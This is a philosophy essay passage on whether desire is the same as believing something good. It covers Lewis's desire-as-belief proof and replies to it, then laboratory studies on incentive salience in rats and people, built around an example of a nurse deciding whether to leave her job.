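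Hunter is somewhat drawn to the idea that "want" has several meanings and that he is describing only one of them. If so, his account could be true and still leave open whether Ana wants to leave in the sense she and her friend disagree about. Otherwise, he has to find a need behind every want. That is hard to do for the woman who wants the stranger rescued from the flooded house, since she will never meet him and his safety isn't something she lacks.

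## Lewis's proof against equating desire with belief in goodness

If wanting something were the same as believing it good, a rational person would want it more as she became surer that it was good, and less as she came to doubt it. David Lewis argued that her wants could not follow her beliefs in this way. His 1988 paper *Desire as Belief*, which shares its title with Gregory's later book, describes a department choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is your old friend, sensible and good company. Meane is quite the opposite but slightly better at philosophy, and you vote for Meane because you believe this appointment would be good, all things considered. Lewis's opponent concludes that a belief has moved you against your desires. Lewis answers that some desires are warm and others cold, and that your desire to hire the best candidate is cold.

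This is close to Hume's appeal to calm desires. The opponent can agree that you have a cold desire to appoint Meane, but reply that this desire is just your belief that the appointment would be good. Lewis meant his proof to rule out that reply.

### Probability and value as numbers

Decision theory represents how strongly a person believes something by a number from 0 to 1. If Ana thinks she is as likely to leave the hospital as to stay, then P(*A*) = 0.5, where *A* is the proposition that she leaves. The probability of *B* given *A* is the share of *A*'s probability that falls on cases where *B* is true as well:

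P(*B* given *A*) = P(*A* and *B*) / P(*A*)

When a rational person learns only *A*, her new probability for *B* is her earlier probability for *B* given *A*. This rule is called Bayesian updating.

V(*A*) stands for how much she desires *A*. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which V(*A*) is an expected value: the average value of the ways *A* could come true, each weighted by its probability given *A*. Levinson's theory of the word "wants" uses a similar expected value.

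Lewis's target is the thesis that, for every proposition *A* and every rational state of mind,

V(*A*) = P(*A* is good)

On the view Lewis argues against, if Ana is 60% confident that leaving would be good, she should desire it to degree 0.6. Goodness is all or nothing here, and only belief comes in degrees. Lewis also gave a version of the proof for degrees of goodness.

### The proof

Lewis later thought his 1988 proof needlessly complicated and in 1996 published a simpler one, which Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, set out. It goes roughly as follows:

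1. **Matching.** Suppose that V(*A*) = P(*A* is good) in every rational state of mind.
2. **Invariance.** Learning *A* does not change V(*A*). V(*A*) is an average over cases in which *A* is true, so the news that *A* is true leaves the weights as they were.
3. **Independence.** Learning *A* turns P(*A* is good) into P(*A* is good, given *A*). By matching, this new probability must equal V(*A*), which has not changed. So P(*A* is good, given *A*) = P(*A* is good).
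4. **Breakdown.** A rational person can learn something that makes these two probabilities unequal, so matching fails.

For example, suppose P(*A*) is 0.5, P(*A* is good) is 0.4, and the two are independent. A colleague who has seen next year's staff list and a report on the health of the accounts office then tells Ana only that she leaves, or leaving would be good, or both. This had a probability of 0.7. Ana rules out the case where neither is true and divides the probabilities of the other cases by 0.7 so that they add up to 1.

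| | Before | After learning "*A*, or *A* is good" |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves, and leaving is good | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| She leaves, and leaving is not good | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| She stays, and leaving is good | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| She stays, and leaving is not good | 0.3 | 0 |
| P(leaving is good) | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| P(leaving is good, given that she leaves) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

By matching, Ana should now desire to leave to degree 0.57. But if she then learned that she will leave, her probability that leaving is good would drop to 0.4, and her desire would have to drop with it, which would violate invariance.

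Hájek and Pettit point out that requiring desire only to be close to belief, or proportional to it, would not help, because the gap can be very large. If P(*A*) were 0.05 and P(*A* is good) were 0.04, the same piece of news would raise the probability that leaving is good to about 0.45 but leave its probability given *A* at 0.04. The proof does not apply to someone who is already certain about what is good. Arló Costa, Collins and Levi (1995) give a simplified proof in *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*, whose title states the result.

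Nothing in the proof depends on what "good" means, so one can replace it with "best for Ana". Piller, in *Doing What Is Best*, takes this as a sign that the proof contains an error. Rational egoism, the view that what a person wants should depend on what she believes is good for her, may be mistaken, but it would be surprising if a few lines of arithmetic could refute it. Piller argues that the proof would also rule out wanting what one believes best by the standards of decision theory, which Lewis himself favoured. That is a good reason to look for an error, though it doesn't show which step contains it.

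### Expected goodness

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, rejects matching and replaces it with the thesis that a rational person desires a thing to the degree that she expects good from it:

V(*A*) = Σ *g* × P(the world is good to degree *g*, given *A*)

Suppose Ana is certain that moving to another desk would do her a little good, worth 2. She thinks leaving has an even chance of doing her a lot of good, worth 20, and would otherwise do her none. If desire matched the probability of goodness, she should want the new desk twice as much as she wants to leave. Broome's thesis implies, much more plausibly, that she should want to leave five times as much as she wants the new desk, because the expected goodness of leaving is 10.

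*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015) gives a case that counts against matching even if Lewis's proof fails. Suppose your friends Ann and Bob fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, and you find saving both of them about twice as desirable as saving her alone. By matching, the probability that it would be good to save both should be about twice a number close to 1, which is impossible. If six friends were in the water, matching would limit your confidence that saving any one of them would be good to at most one in six.

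Broome's thesis avoids Lewis's proof because its weights are already probabilities given *A*, so learning *A* does not change them. The thesis doesn't settle whether desire is a kind of belief. Broome thinks Humeans should accept it too, since they can hold that people's desires ultimately determine how good an outcome is.

Lewis did not try to refute a closely related thesis, on which V(*A*) is the probability that something objectively good happens, given *A*. Campbell (2017) reports in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* that Lewis called this "not the right form of anti-Humeanism". It implies that all rational people ultimately want the same thing, whereas Lewis was interested in opponents who think equally rational and well-informed people can want different things. He gave the same answer to Huw Price, who had proposed that V(*A*) equals P(*A* is good, given *A*).

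Broome's thesis has two drawbacks. First, the evaluative beliefs it uses are about complete outcomes. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, thinks it natural to also want an account of more ordinary beliefs, for example of how believing that giving this money to charity is good could motivate someone. Ana's judgement that leaving is best for her is a belief of this kind. Second, Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. The thesis is consistent with decision theory, but accepting it may mean giving up one of those conditions.

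### Goodness that depends on who is judging

The proof assumes that "*A* is good" expresses the same proposition before and after Ana hears from her colleague. Hájek and Pettit deny this. If what counts as good depends partly on the agent's own state of mind, the proposition may change whenever her probabilities do. In that case, 0.57 and 0.4 may be probabilities of different propositions, so the difference between them doesn't show that matching has failed.

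Lewis had anticipated this reply and thought it "too easy". If any proposition may stand in for "*A* is good" at any moment, one can nearly always find one with the right probability, but nothing would make it a proposition about goodness. Hájek and Pettit respond that several familiar theories of ethics restrict the choice. On one, which G. E. Moore called subjectivism, a speaker who calls something good reports that she approves of it. Many consequentialists hold that the right action for a person is the one that maximises expected good by her own probabilities, so what is right for her changes as those probabilities change.

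Subjectivism notoriously makes disagreement hard to explain, because if I report my approval and you report your disapproval, we may both be correct. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people who assume they have similar minds can treat a difference in approval as a sign that one of them is mistaken. This seems to reasonably explain why people bother to argue.

On such a theory, if Ana's judgement that "leaving is best for me" means something like "leaving would satisfy my desires", her confidence in it could well match the strength of her desire, because the judgement would be about her desires. But she would already have to want to leave, or want something that leaving would bring, for the judgement to be true, so it would be a poor candidate for the want itself. Hájek and Pettit concede that their reply may not conflict with the spirit of Hume's view, since he presumably meant to separate desires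 from beliefs about things other than those desires.

### Whether news that something is true changes how much one wants it

Stefánsson (2014), in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, argues that invariance conflicts with Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis used. On the usual interpretation of that theory, V(*A*) measures how welcome the news that *A* would be. News one already has is neither welcome nor unwelcome, so learning *A* should make V(*A*) neutral.

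Suppose leaving is worth 0.8 to Ana and staying 0.2, and she thinks they are equally likely. She expects 0.5 on average, so news that she will leave would be an improvement of 0.3. Once she is 90% sure of leaving, she expects 0.74, and the same news would be an improvement of only 0.06. When she is certain, it is no improvement. Bradley and Stefánsson add that people would pay less for something once they knew they were getting it anyway, and they quote Socrates's remark in the *Symposium* that everyone who desires something desires what he does not already have. This fits well with Velleman's claim that nobody can desire what she thinks has already happened.

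Lewis defended invariance by considering possibilities so specific that they settle what is good. In one of them, pain is the only good and we are all about to be in excruciating pain for ever. Lewis said he would have to value this possibility highly, because in it pain *is* good, although he gave it almost no chance of being true. Since his actual opinions about pain made no difference to how highly he valued it, learning something new would make no difference either. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that a possibility this specific would have to specify how good it is itself, and that defenders of matching needn't accept that such propositions exist.

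The disagreement is partly about what V measures. The news value of leaving falls to neutral as Ana becomes certain that she will leave, but the value she gives to a life in which she has left could stay at 0.8. If we measure desire by news value, Lewis's proof fails at invariance. But matching then requires Ana's confidence that leaving is good to change just because she has become surer that she will leave. Bradley and Stefánsson admit that people who think goodness is objective may find this unacceptable, but answer that only the numerical scale has changed, not the ranking of outcomes. Their point about measurement is fair, but it makes matching much less like the natural idea that people want what they think good.

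Rejecting invariance is also a problem for Broome's thesis, because learning *A* changes its news value but not its expected goodness as Broome defines it. Bradley and Stefánsson make the two equal again by letting the set of outcomes that count as good to a given degree change as the person learns, a view close to Hájek and Pettit's.

### Causal decision theory

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest that Lewis's opponent could adopt causal decision theory. In Jeffrey's theory, an action's value depends partly on what the action would be evidence of, whereas in causal decision theory it depends only on what the action would bring about. Suppose leaving her job is worth 1 to Ana if she is healthy and 0.4 if she has a hidden illness that changing jobs would not affect. She thinks there is a 0.3 chance that she is ill. But people with the illness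 tend to leave their jobs, so if she learned she was going to leave, she would raise this to 0.8.

Jeffrey's value for leaving is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, whether or not she has learned that she will leave. The causal value of leaving is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82 before she learns this and 0.52 after. Invariance therefore fails for causal value, and Lewis's proof no longer works as he stated it.

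Williams answers that one can repair the proof. An agent who knows all the relevant causal facts learns nothing about them from her own action, so for her the two kinds of value coincide. In the example, if Ana knew whether she was ill, deciding to leave would tell her nothing about her health. Matching is supposed to hold for every rational agent, including one who knows these facts, so Lewis's original argument applies to such an agent.

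One version of causal decision theory does escape Lewis's proof. Collins (1996), in *Supposition and Choice*, explains it by comparing possibilities to points on a table covered with mud, where the mud is deeper over the more probable points. Updating on *A* in the usual way wipes off all the mud outside the region where *A* is true. An alternative method, called imaging, slides each bit of that mud to the nearest point inside the region. Collins proves that if desire depends on where the mud ends up after sliding, matching holds. "*A* is good" is then true at exactly those points whose mud ends up somewhere good, whether it slid there or was there already, so it means that if *A* were true, things would turn out well.

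This is quite a natural way to understand Ana's judgement about leaving. Williams objects, however, that imaging handles risk badly. Imagine a game in which you toss a fair coin many times. If it always lands heads you go to hell, and otherwise you get two sweets. If you don't play, you get one. On some theories of conditionals, it is true that if you played, the coin would not land heads every time. Imaging then gives hell no weight, so playing for the extra sweet comes out as the better choice. The example depends on those theories, but Williams thinks similar cases will arise whenever imaging departs from the known chances.

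### Keeping goodness and fact apart

In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) keep both matching and invariance and deny that learning must break independence. They divide each possible world into a factual part and an evaluative part, and set the world's probability to the product of the two parts' probabilities. Learning a plain fact then never changes the probability of a purely evaluative claim. Ana's colleague told her "you will leave, or leaving would be good", which combines a factual claim with an evaluative one, so learning it isn't learning a plain fact.

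They add that where facts and goodness are correlated, we should not expect invariance anyway. In their example, people who are good at the high jump but poor at sprinting prefer a measure of athletic ability that favours jumping. If they learned that they would do well in the sprint, they might prefer one that favours sprinting.

The construction shows that matching is consistent in some non-trivial cases, but Ana's is not one of them. Her main evidence that leaving would be good for her consists of facts about her headaches and long hours. If she learned that the other hospital was worse, she should become less confident that leaving would be good. "Leaving would be good" is therefore not a purely evaluative claim in Bradley and List's sense. They find the thesis least objectionable when it is restricted to complete descriptions of the facts, and "Ana leaves" is far from complete.

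Williams suspects a different part of the breakdown step. Even if all rational learning follows Bayes's rule, some propositions may be impossible to learn rationally without also changing one's mind about what is good. If so, the proof could not simply assume that Ana can rationally learn "*A*, or *A* is good" and nothing else. The story about the colleague makes such news seem possible, but a defender of matching could insist that anyone who receives it must also revise her views about goodness. The defender would then need a new account of how people should respond to evidence.

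Campbell accepts invariance but argues that the proof is unsound because it treats "*A*" and "*A* is good" as logically independent. He lets *H* be the claim that a good state of affairs obtains, and derives from matching that P(*A* is good) must always equal P(*H*, given *A*). This probability already assumes *A*, so learning *A* does not change it, and probabilistic independence can never fail.

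This derivation doesn't remove the contradiction. If "leaving is good" is an ordinary proposition, true in some possibilities and false in others, Ana can still learn that it or *A* is true, and the arithmetic in the table follows. Campbell has shown that matching requires independence to hold always. Lewis would accept this, since his proof uses the same requirement to refute matching. Campbell's reply would succeed if "leaving is good" were not an ordinary proposition, as some philosophers hold of "if" sentences. Campbell notes that Lewis could appeal to his earlier argument that no proposition's probability can always match a conditional probability in this way, but considers that argument controversial and distinct from the proof discussed here.

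### Ideal agents and running estimates

Matching is a thesis about rational people. Bradley and Stefánsson stress that it would be obviously false of ordinary people, who often fail to want what they think good. They also point out that a Humean could accept the thesis, because rationality can require two distinct states to match. So a successful defence of matching would not show that Ana's judgement and her want are the same state.

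If Lewis's proof works, it counts against the view that believing something good and wanting it are the same state, at least where confidence is meant to measure the strength of desire. If they were the same state, they would match in everyone, including perfectly rational people. Byrne and Hájek suggest that the proof may apply only to "hyper-idealised" agents. Someone could then say that belief and desire are one state in human beings but not in perfect reasoners, though it would be odd if becoming more rational split one state into two. The proof doesn't directly affect Gregory's non-formal version, which ties the strength of a desire to how weighty a reason seems, not to how probable it is that the thing is good.

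It also has little bearing on Ana's judgement if that judgement is a running estimate of reward. Suppose half her weeks at the hospital are worth 1 to her and half are worth 7. The learning rule that moves her estimate part of the way towards each new reward will keep it around 4, the average. If what her brain treats as reward is really good for her, this estimate is much closer to Broome's expected goodness than to a probability that staying is good, which the rule never calculates.

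Under Broome's thesis, such an estimate could match the strength of a rational desire if Ana cared only about her own good. But she also cares about the payroll and her promise to her manager, so her desire to leave could rationally be much weaker than the estimate alone would suggest.

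## Laboratory experiments on desire and expected benefit

If Ana's judgement is a running estimate of reward, laboratory experiments bear on whether it amounts to wanting to leave. Experimenters can change what an animal has learned to expect from something, or how strongly the animal pursues it, and see whether one can change without the other. The subjects are usually rats. Nobody knows whether a rat judges anything to be best for itself, but rats do learn how much reward to expect, and on this reading of "implicit", Ana's judgement is mostly that kind of expectation.

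### Measuring pull, pleasure and expectation

Experimenters measure how strongly something attracts a rat by how readily the rat approaches and how hard it will work to get there, for example by climbing a barrier or poking its nose into a hole. They measure pleasure by watching the rat's face, because rats, like human infants, smack their lips at tastes they enjoy. In *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished paper, the philosopher Peter Carruthers summarises experiments that separate the two by stimulating parts of the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain. Stimulating one part makes a rat show more pleasure in its food but doesn't make it eat more. Stimulating another makes the rat eat more vigorously and work harder for food, without showing more pleasure.

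Expectation has no such outward sign, so experimenters usually infer it from training. A rat that has often heard a tone just before getting sugar has presumably learned to expect sugar when it hears the tone. Experimenters can then play the tone without giving sugar, so that the rat learns nothing new about sugar during the test.

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge uses such measures to distinguish two kinds of wanting. Cognitive desire is the ordinary, goal-directed kind, which depends on how good a person or animal expects something to be. The other is incentive salience, which he writes as "wanting", in quotation marks. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, describe it as a magnet-like quality that makes a reward, or a cue for one, attract an animal's attention and draw the animal towards it. They think it can increase while the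 animal's expectations and enjoyment stay the same. If so, expecting to benefit from a thing and being drawn to it are different states.

Wanting and liking also differ slightly in people's reports about themselves. Weber, Kahnt and colleagues (2018), in *Frontostriatal pathways gate processing of behaviorally relevant reward dimensions*, asked 28 people to rate how much they wanted and how much they liked various everyday items, such as a game of pick-up sticks. The participants then played a game in which they won half of the items, and rated them all again. Their wanting ratings fell for the items they had won, and their liking ratings fell for the items they had lost. The other ratings did not change. The fall in wanting for items they had won fits Socrates's remark that people desire what they do not already have.

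The separation was small, however, since the two ratings correlated at about 0.79 before the game and 0.78 after it. Weber and colleagues also used "wanting" in its everyday sense, so their results don't show that incentive salience exists. Berridge's evidence for it comes mainly from studies of rats.

### The electrified rod

Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, tried to make rats pursue something that hurt them. The amygdala is part of the brain that helps give things emotional significance. The experimenters used a virus to make cells in its central part sensitive to light, and implanted optical fibres so that a laser could activate those cells. Sixteen rats received this treatment, and six control rats received a similar virus that left their cells unresponsive to the laser. A metal rod wrapped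 in electrified wire stuck out from one wall of the chamber. The laser came on whenever a rat was within two centimetres of the rod, and any rat that touched the rod got a shock.

The control rats touched the rod once or twice and then kept as far away as they could. Many of them kicked bedding towards it, which rats also do to predators. The stimulated rats kept coming back. They took about five shocks in the first 20-minute session, seven in the second and eight in the third, and about two thirds of them nibbled or chewed the rod. They flinched at each shock just as the control rats did.

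In a smaller test, the experimenters put a large block between the rat and the rod. All five stimulated rats climbed over it to touch the rod, and they climbed over again after the experimenters put them back, about five times each in 15 minutes. The five control rats each climbed over at most once and got no shocks. Stimulated rats also poked their noses into a hole to hear a sound that had accompanied the rod, far more than to hear a sound from their home cage.

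Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment to find out which cells in the central amygdala were responsible. In one group the laser activated cells of every type. In the others it activated only cells with D1 dopamine receptors, only cells with D2 receptors, or only cells that release CRF, a chemical messenger. Dopamine is a messenger the brain uses in learning about rewards and pursuing them, and the two kinds of receptor respond to it differently. Each session ended after 20 minutes or 20 shocks, whichever came first.

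| Cells the laser activated | Number of rats | Mean shocks per session, days 1–3 | Day 4, laser off | Day 5, laser on again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 26 | 13.9 | 3.0 | 11.2 |
| D1 only | 19 | 14.5 | 2.1 | 11.5 |
| D2 only | 4 | Rats avoided the rod | 0.8 | Few or none |
| CRF only | 8 | Rats avoided the rod | 1.5 | Few or none |

Control rats averaged 1.8 shocks over the first three days. Activating the D1 cells was therefore enough to produce the whole effect. The D2 group had only four rats, so it is less certain that D2 cells contribute nothing. In a longer barrier test, the 13 D1 rats crossed the barrier and touched the rod about 10 times in 20 minutes. The 17 rats with general stimulation did so about 12 times, and the eight control rats 1.4 times.

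A desire for the laser does not seem to fully explain why the rats put up with the shocks. They could have kept the laser on without being shocked by staying close to the rod and not touching it, but none did. Nguyen and Berridge also let the rats switch the laser on themselves, away from the rod. Nearly 40% of the rats with general stimulation and 20% of the D1 rats never worked for it, yet these rats took almost as many shocks from the rod as the others. Some rats may still have touched the rod partly to get the laser, since those that worked for it tended to take slightly more shocks.

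There is also evidence against the possibility that the stimulation dulled the pain. The rats flinched, and when the laser stayed off on the fourth day, they began to avoid the rod almost at once, apparently because they had learned that it hurt. In a different setting, Warlow and colleagues found that the same stimulation increased fear. When a tone warned of an inescapable shock through the floor, rats froze for longer if the laser was on, whereas a painkiller should have made them freeze for less time.

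A third test used a dummy rod that looked much the same but gave no shocks. Stimulated rats touched it no more than control rats did, and both research teams conclude that the shocks helped make the real rod attractive. The figures give this conclusion only limited support. In the later study, stimulated rats touched the dummy rod 18 to 20 times on average, more often than they touched the electrified one, although the limit of 20 shocks may have kept down the count for the electrified rod. Control rats touched the dummy about 26 times and the electrified rod fewer than twice. Stimulation may mostly have removed the avoidance that a shock normally causes.

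But the stimulated rats do seem to have been attracted to the rod, since rats that had merely stopped avoiding it would probably not have spent so much time beside it. The rod took up about 2% of the floor, and stimulated rats spent between a third and almost half of each session within two centimetres of it. They also climbed the barrier about 13 times per session, counting the crossings that didn't end in a shock. Control rats climbed it about seven times, so some of the climbing was ordinary exploration.

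It doesn't follow that the rats wanted to be hurt. Warlow and colleagues noticed that, rather than throwing themselves on the rod, the rats sniffed it closely, sometimes held a paw back for a moment as if to avoid a shock, and eventually got too near. Nguyen and Berridge also think it more accurate to say that the rats "wanted" the rod than that they "wanted" the shocks. Similarly, a person can be unable to stop touching a loose tooth but not want the pain.

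If attraction to the rod is a kind of wanting, these experiments count against the claim that wanting requires expecting a benefit. But nobody measured what the rats expected while the laser was on. On the fourth day they behaved as if they expected pain, but the stimulation could have made them expect something good while it lasted.

### Salt that a rat has never needed

Another set of experiments closes part of this gap by changing the rat's body instead of stimulating its brain. In a study that Zhang and colleagues describe, rats learned that one tone came before a squirt of salt water into the mouth. The water was three times as salty as the sea, and the rats found it unpleasant. A second tone came before sugar water, and nothing followed a third. The experimenters recorded from cells in the ventral pallidum, a region that they think passes on the signals for incentive salience. At first,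 only the sugar tone made these cells fire strongly.

The experimenters then used drugs to deplete the rats of sodium overnight. This gave the rats an appetite for salt. They had never had one before, because laboratory food contains plenty of salt. The next day the rats heard the tones again but got nothing to taste. The salt tone now made the cells fire at least as strongly as the sugar tone, while the tone that meant nothing had no greater effect than before.

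Firing in the ventral pallidum is only indirect evidence that a cue attracts rats, but other experiments found a matching change in behaviour. In some, the cue was a bitter or sour taste that had been mixed with salt during training. When the rats later needed salt, they sought out and drank the bitter or sour liquid even though it no longer contained any. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge reported that salt-depleted rats approach a cue they had learned to avoid, before they have ever liked the taste of the salt.

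A running estimate of reward can't explain this by itself, because it changes only when a new reward arrives, and every squirt of salt these rats had tasted was unpleasant. Unlike the shock rod, the salt was good for the rats by the time its cue attracted them. Their attraction to the cue matched their interests more closely than anything they had learned from past rewards did.

### A model in which pull changes and prediction does not

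Some earlier modellers had treated incentive salience as simply the learned value of a cue. Zhang and colleagues add a factor, κ (the Greek letter kappa), for the state of the body at the moment when the animal meets the cue. In most situations it multiplies the learned value:

pull = κ × *V*

Here *V* is the value the animal has learned to expect after the cue, and κ is 1 when the animal is in the same state as when it learned. Suppose a rat has learned a value of 1.3 for a tone that comes before sugar. When κ is 1, the pull of the tone is also 1.3. If the rat gets hungrier and κ rises to 2, the pull is 2.6. If it has just eaten its fill and κ falls to 0.2, the pull is 0.26. *V* stays at 1.3 throughout, because the rat has learned nothing new about the tone or the sugar.

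Multiplication doesn't work for salt, because κ is always positive. If the salt tone has a learned value of −1.3, then raising κ to 5 gives −6.5, so the need for salt would make the tone more repulsive. For cases in which something changes from bad to good, the model adds instead of multiplying:

pull = *V* + log κ

The natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.6, so the pull is −1.3 + 1.6 = 0.3 and the tone is now slightly attractive. Multiplying learned values by a negative κ could also make the tone attractive, but it would reverse the order of the animal's preferences. Suppose a weak salt solution has a learned value of −0.5 and a strong one −1.3. Multiplying both by −1 would make the strong solution better, while adding 1.6 keeps the weak one ahead, at 1.1 to 0.3. Zhang and colleagues think addition is closer to what happens when an animal's tastes reverse, since the option it liked best often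 remains the best.

A model that multiplies in some situations and adds in others can fit a wide range of results. The experimenters also infer κ from the changes it is supposed to explain, rather than measuring it directly. They accept that multiplication alone might explain the cell recordings, since a cell can't fire at a rate below zero. The model is therefore better seen as a precise description of how pull and prediction could separate than as independent evidence that they do.

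Some of that evidence comes from an experiment with amphetamine, a drug that increases dopamine activity. Rats learned that one tone came before a second tone, which came before sugar. The first tone was the earliest sign of the sugar, the rats poked their noses into the dish most eagerly at the second, and the sugar itself gave the pleasure. Amphetamine mainly increased the response of cells in the ventral pallidum to the second tone. If the cells tracked prediction, it should mainly have increased their response to the first tone, and if they tracked pleasure, their response to the sugar. Heavy doses of amphetamine a month earlier had a similar effect on the response to the second tone, and the two effects added together.

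### Actions that wait for a taste

In other experiments, rats' behaviour depends much more closely on the benefit they have learned to expect. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine studied rats that had learned to pull a chain for food. According to Carruthers, the rats then received a drug that would make the food disgust them, but at first they kept working hard at the chain in a test where no food arrived. They stopped only after they had come into contact with the food again in their new state.

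Bosulu, Allaire and colleagues (2022) write in *"Wanting" versus "needing" related value* that a state of need such as hunger can change how much a new food guides an animal's choices, but only after the animal has eaten it in that state and felt the benefit. Psychologists call this incentive learning. Despite the name, it concerns goal-directed action, not incentive salience.

In the salt experiments, a change in the body altered how attractive the salt cue was at once, before the rats had tasted any salt, whereas the rats at the chain had to taste the food before their behaviour changed. It is hard to see how a single state could explain both the approach to the cue and the pulling of the chain, since it would have to be both quick and slow to change. The experiments used different foods, bodily changes and tasks, so a study that measured both kinds of behaviour in the same rats would be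 more convincing. But together they are good evidence that incentive salience and cognitive desire are two states.

Incentive learning is also the best laboratory support for Ana's friend. A rat's goal-directed actions depend on what it has learned from experience about an outcome's worth, and Ana has learned from six years of experience what her job is worth to her. If her mind works in a similar way, her low estimate of staying should affect what she sets out to do. But she has no such experience of leaving. Her estimate for leaving may be higher only because her estimate for staying has fallen, and a rat in her position would have to try the alternative before working for it.

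Even in the rat, the learned value of food produces the action only together with the knowledge that pulling the chain brings food. When the chain no longer works, a rat that is acting for a goal stops pulling, though it values food as much as before. On Michael Smith's dispositional definition, the rat may still want the food, since it would pull if it thought that pulling would help. The learned value helps to explain this readiness to pull, but it could do so without being the desire itself.

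### Health, hunger and the value of food

People can judge that a food is good for them without tasting it again, so experiments on food choice come closer to Ana's kind of judgement. In an experiment published in 2009, Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned the brains of dieters choosing among foods they had already rated for taste and healthiness. In all the dieters, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, rose with the value they placed on the food. This activity reflected both health and taste in dieters who showed self-control, but only taste in the others.

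Both groups of dieters could say which foods were healthy. If the brain activity is a fair measure of how much they wanted each food, then judging that a food is good for oneself can contribute to wanting it, but doesn't always. This is evidence against the claim that the judgement is the want. It is weaker evidence against the claim that judging something *best* for oneself is enough for wanting it, because a dieter can accept that celery is healthy and still think that, all things considered, cake would do him more good this evening. The dieters with self-control also show that wanting food need not be a matter of how pleasant it will be.

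Bosulu and colleagues looked for a similar separation between wanting and needing by combining the results of brain-scanning studies. For wanting, they used 34 experiments (3,306 participants) in which a cue signalled that people could win a reward. For needing, they used 38 experiments (733 participants) in which hungry people saw, smelled or tasted food. Reward cues consistently activated the ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine cells, along with the striatum and pallidum. In hungry people, food consistently activated the middle of the insula, a region that registers the condition of the body. Bosulu and colleagues conclude that need can direct people's choices, but wanting does more to get them to act.

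However, the wanting experiments mostly offered money or points, which people had to respond to win, while the needing experiments all used food and often required people only to look or taste. Some of the difference in brain activity could come from using money rather than food. The results for hunger also included parts of the striatum, so the separation was not complete.

In these experiments, needing means lacking something the body requires. This is closer to Hunter's notion of a need than to a judgement, since a hungry person may not have judged that food would be good for her, and someone who has just eaten may judge that he needs more iron. The meta-analysis therefore provides little evidence about whether judging and wanting can occur separately. It does suggest that a real benefit to the body isn't enough to make someone want it unless something in the surroundings offers it.

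### What kind of state incentive salience is

The rod experiments tell us about desire only if incentive salience is a desire. Carruthers argues that it is a goal, or something very like an intention. In his example, he decides that a round of solitaire will be his last but finds himself dealing another, though he neither enjoys it nor expects to enjoy winning. He still seems in some sense to want to win. He thinks that this isn't just a habit, because people in a similar state, such as some addicts, will take an entirely new route to what they are after and get upset if they can't have it. He concludes that people acquire goals in two ways. They can imagine the options and see which they like the thought of, or a cue can give them a goal directly, without their noticing.

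Carruthers left the paper unpublished after a reviewer pointed out how much it overlapped with an essay by Richard Holton and Berridge. A more serious problem is with his main evidence that cues create goals directly. Until a rat tastes a food again, it will work for that food even if the taste would now disgust it. This is the slow kind of change, whereas incentive salience in the salt experiments is distinctive because it changes before any new taste. If Carruthers is right about the rats at the chain, their goals are probably something other than incentive salience.

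The rod experiments fit Carruthers's view in some respects. The rats climbed an unfamiliar barrier, which looks more like acting for a goal than like a reflex. But when the D1 rats could poke their noses into two holes, only one of which played the sound they associated with the rod, they poked both equally. They poked more than on a day when that hole played a safe sound, so the sound seems to have excited them without their working out how to get it. However, Nguyen and Berridge gave them only one session to learn, and report that rats in the earlier study did choose the right hole. Goals also tend to last. Someone who fails to open a stuck window is likely to try again when she next notices it. The rats mostly lost interest in the rod as soon as the laser was off, although Carruthers could reply that the laser gave them a new goal each time.

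Under Schroeder's learning-based definition, their loss of interest would also be evidence against calling the state a desire, because the rod stopped working as a reward.

Another criticism follows from the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls's stricter definition of motivation. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls (2025) defines motivational states as those in which an animal acts to obtain a reward it anticipates or to avoid something unpleasant, and he contrasts these with conditioned responses. When Pavlov's dog salivates at a bell, the bell can produce the saliva directly, without the dog having to represent a goal. Zhang and colleagues themselves call incentive salience essentially a Pavlovian response. If incentive salience only makes a rat walk up to a cue and chew it, by this definition it isn't motivation, and calling it "wanting" is misleading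 even in quotation marks.

But incentive salience seems to do more than that, since the rats also climbed the barrier to get to the rod. Rolls defines a reward as anything an animal will work for, so by his definition the rod was a reward for these rats. They would then have been acting for an anticipated reward, and so would have been motivated after all. But anticipating a reward in this sense doesn't imply anticipating a benefit. Rolls also thinks that reasoning can give people different goals from those their emotions give them. If so, Ana could conclude that leaving is best while other parts of her mind still direct her towards staying.

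Incentive salience is probably best regarded as a component of ordinary wanting that can also occur without the rest. A hungry woman who smells bread usually notices it at once, expects to enjoy it and decides to buy some. The bread's pull on her is one part of wanting it, along with the expectation and the goal. In the stimulated rats, the pull seems to have occurred without any expectation of benefit. We can call this wanting in the behavioural sense, because it made the rats ready to act in more than one way to reach the rod. It is harder to say whether they also found the rod appealing, as attraction in Heathwood's sense requires.

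Behaviour alone wouldn't settle that even in people. Nguyen and Berridge mention a study in which volunteers said they would pay to avoid an electric shock. When they were left alone for 15 minutes with nothing to do but press a button that shocked them, several pressed it, and one did so 190 times. Perhaps the button attracted him in the way the rod attracted the rats. Or he may just have been very bored and pressed it because he judged that a shock was better for him than nothing.

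Someone who thinks that desires are appearances of value could say that the laser made the rod seem good to the rats. Their flinching wouldn't refute this, since paint can look delicious even to someone who knows it tastes awful. Carruthers would disagree, because he takes seeing something as good to be part of liking and separates it from "wanting". Rats can't report how the rod seems to them, so these experiments don't decide between the two views.

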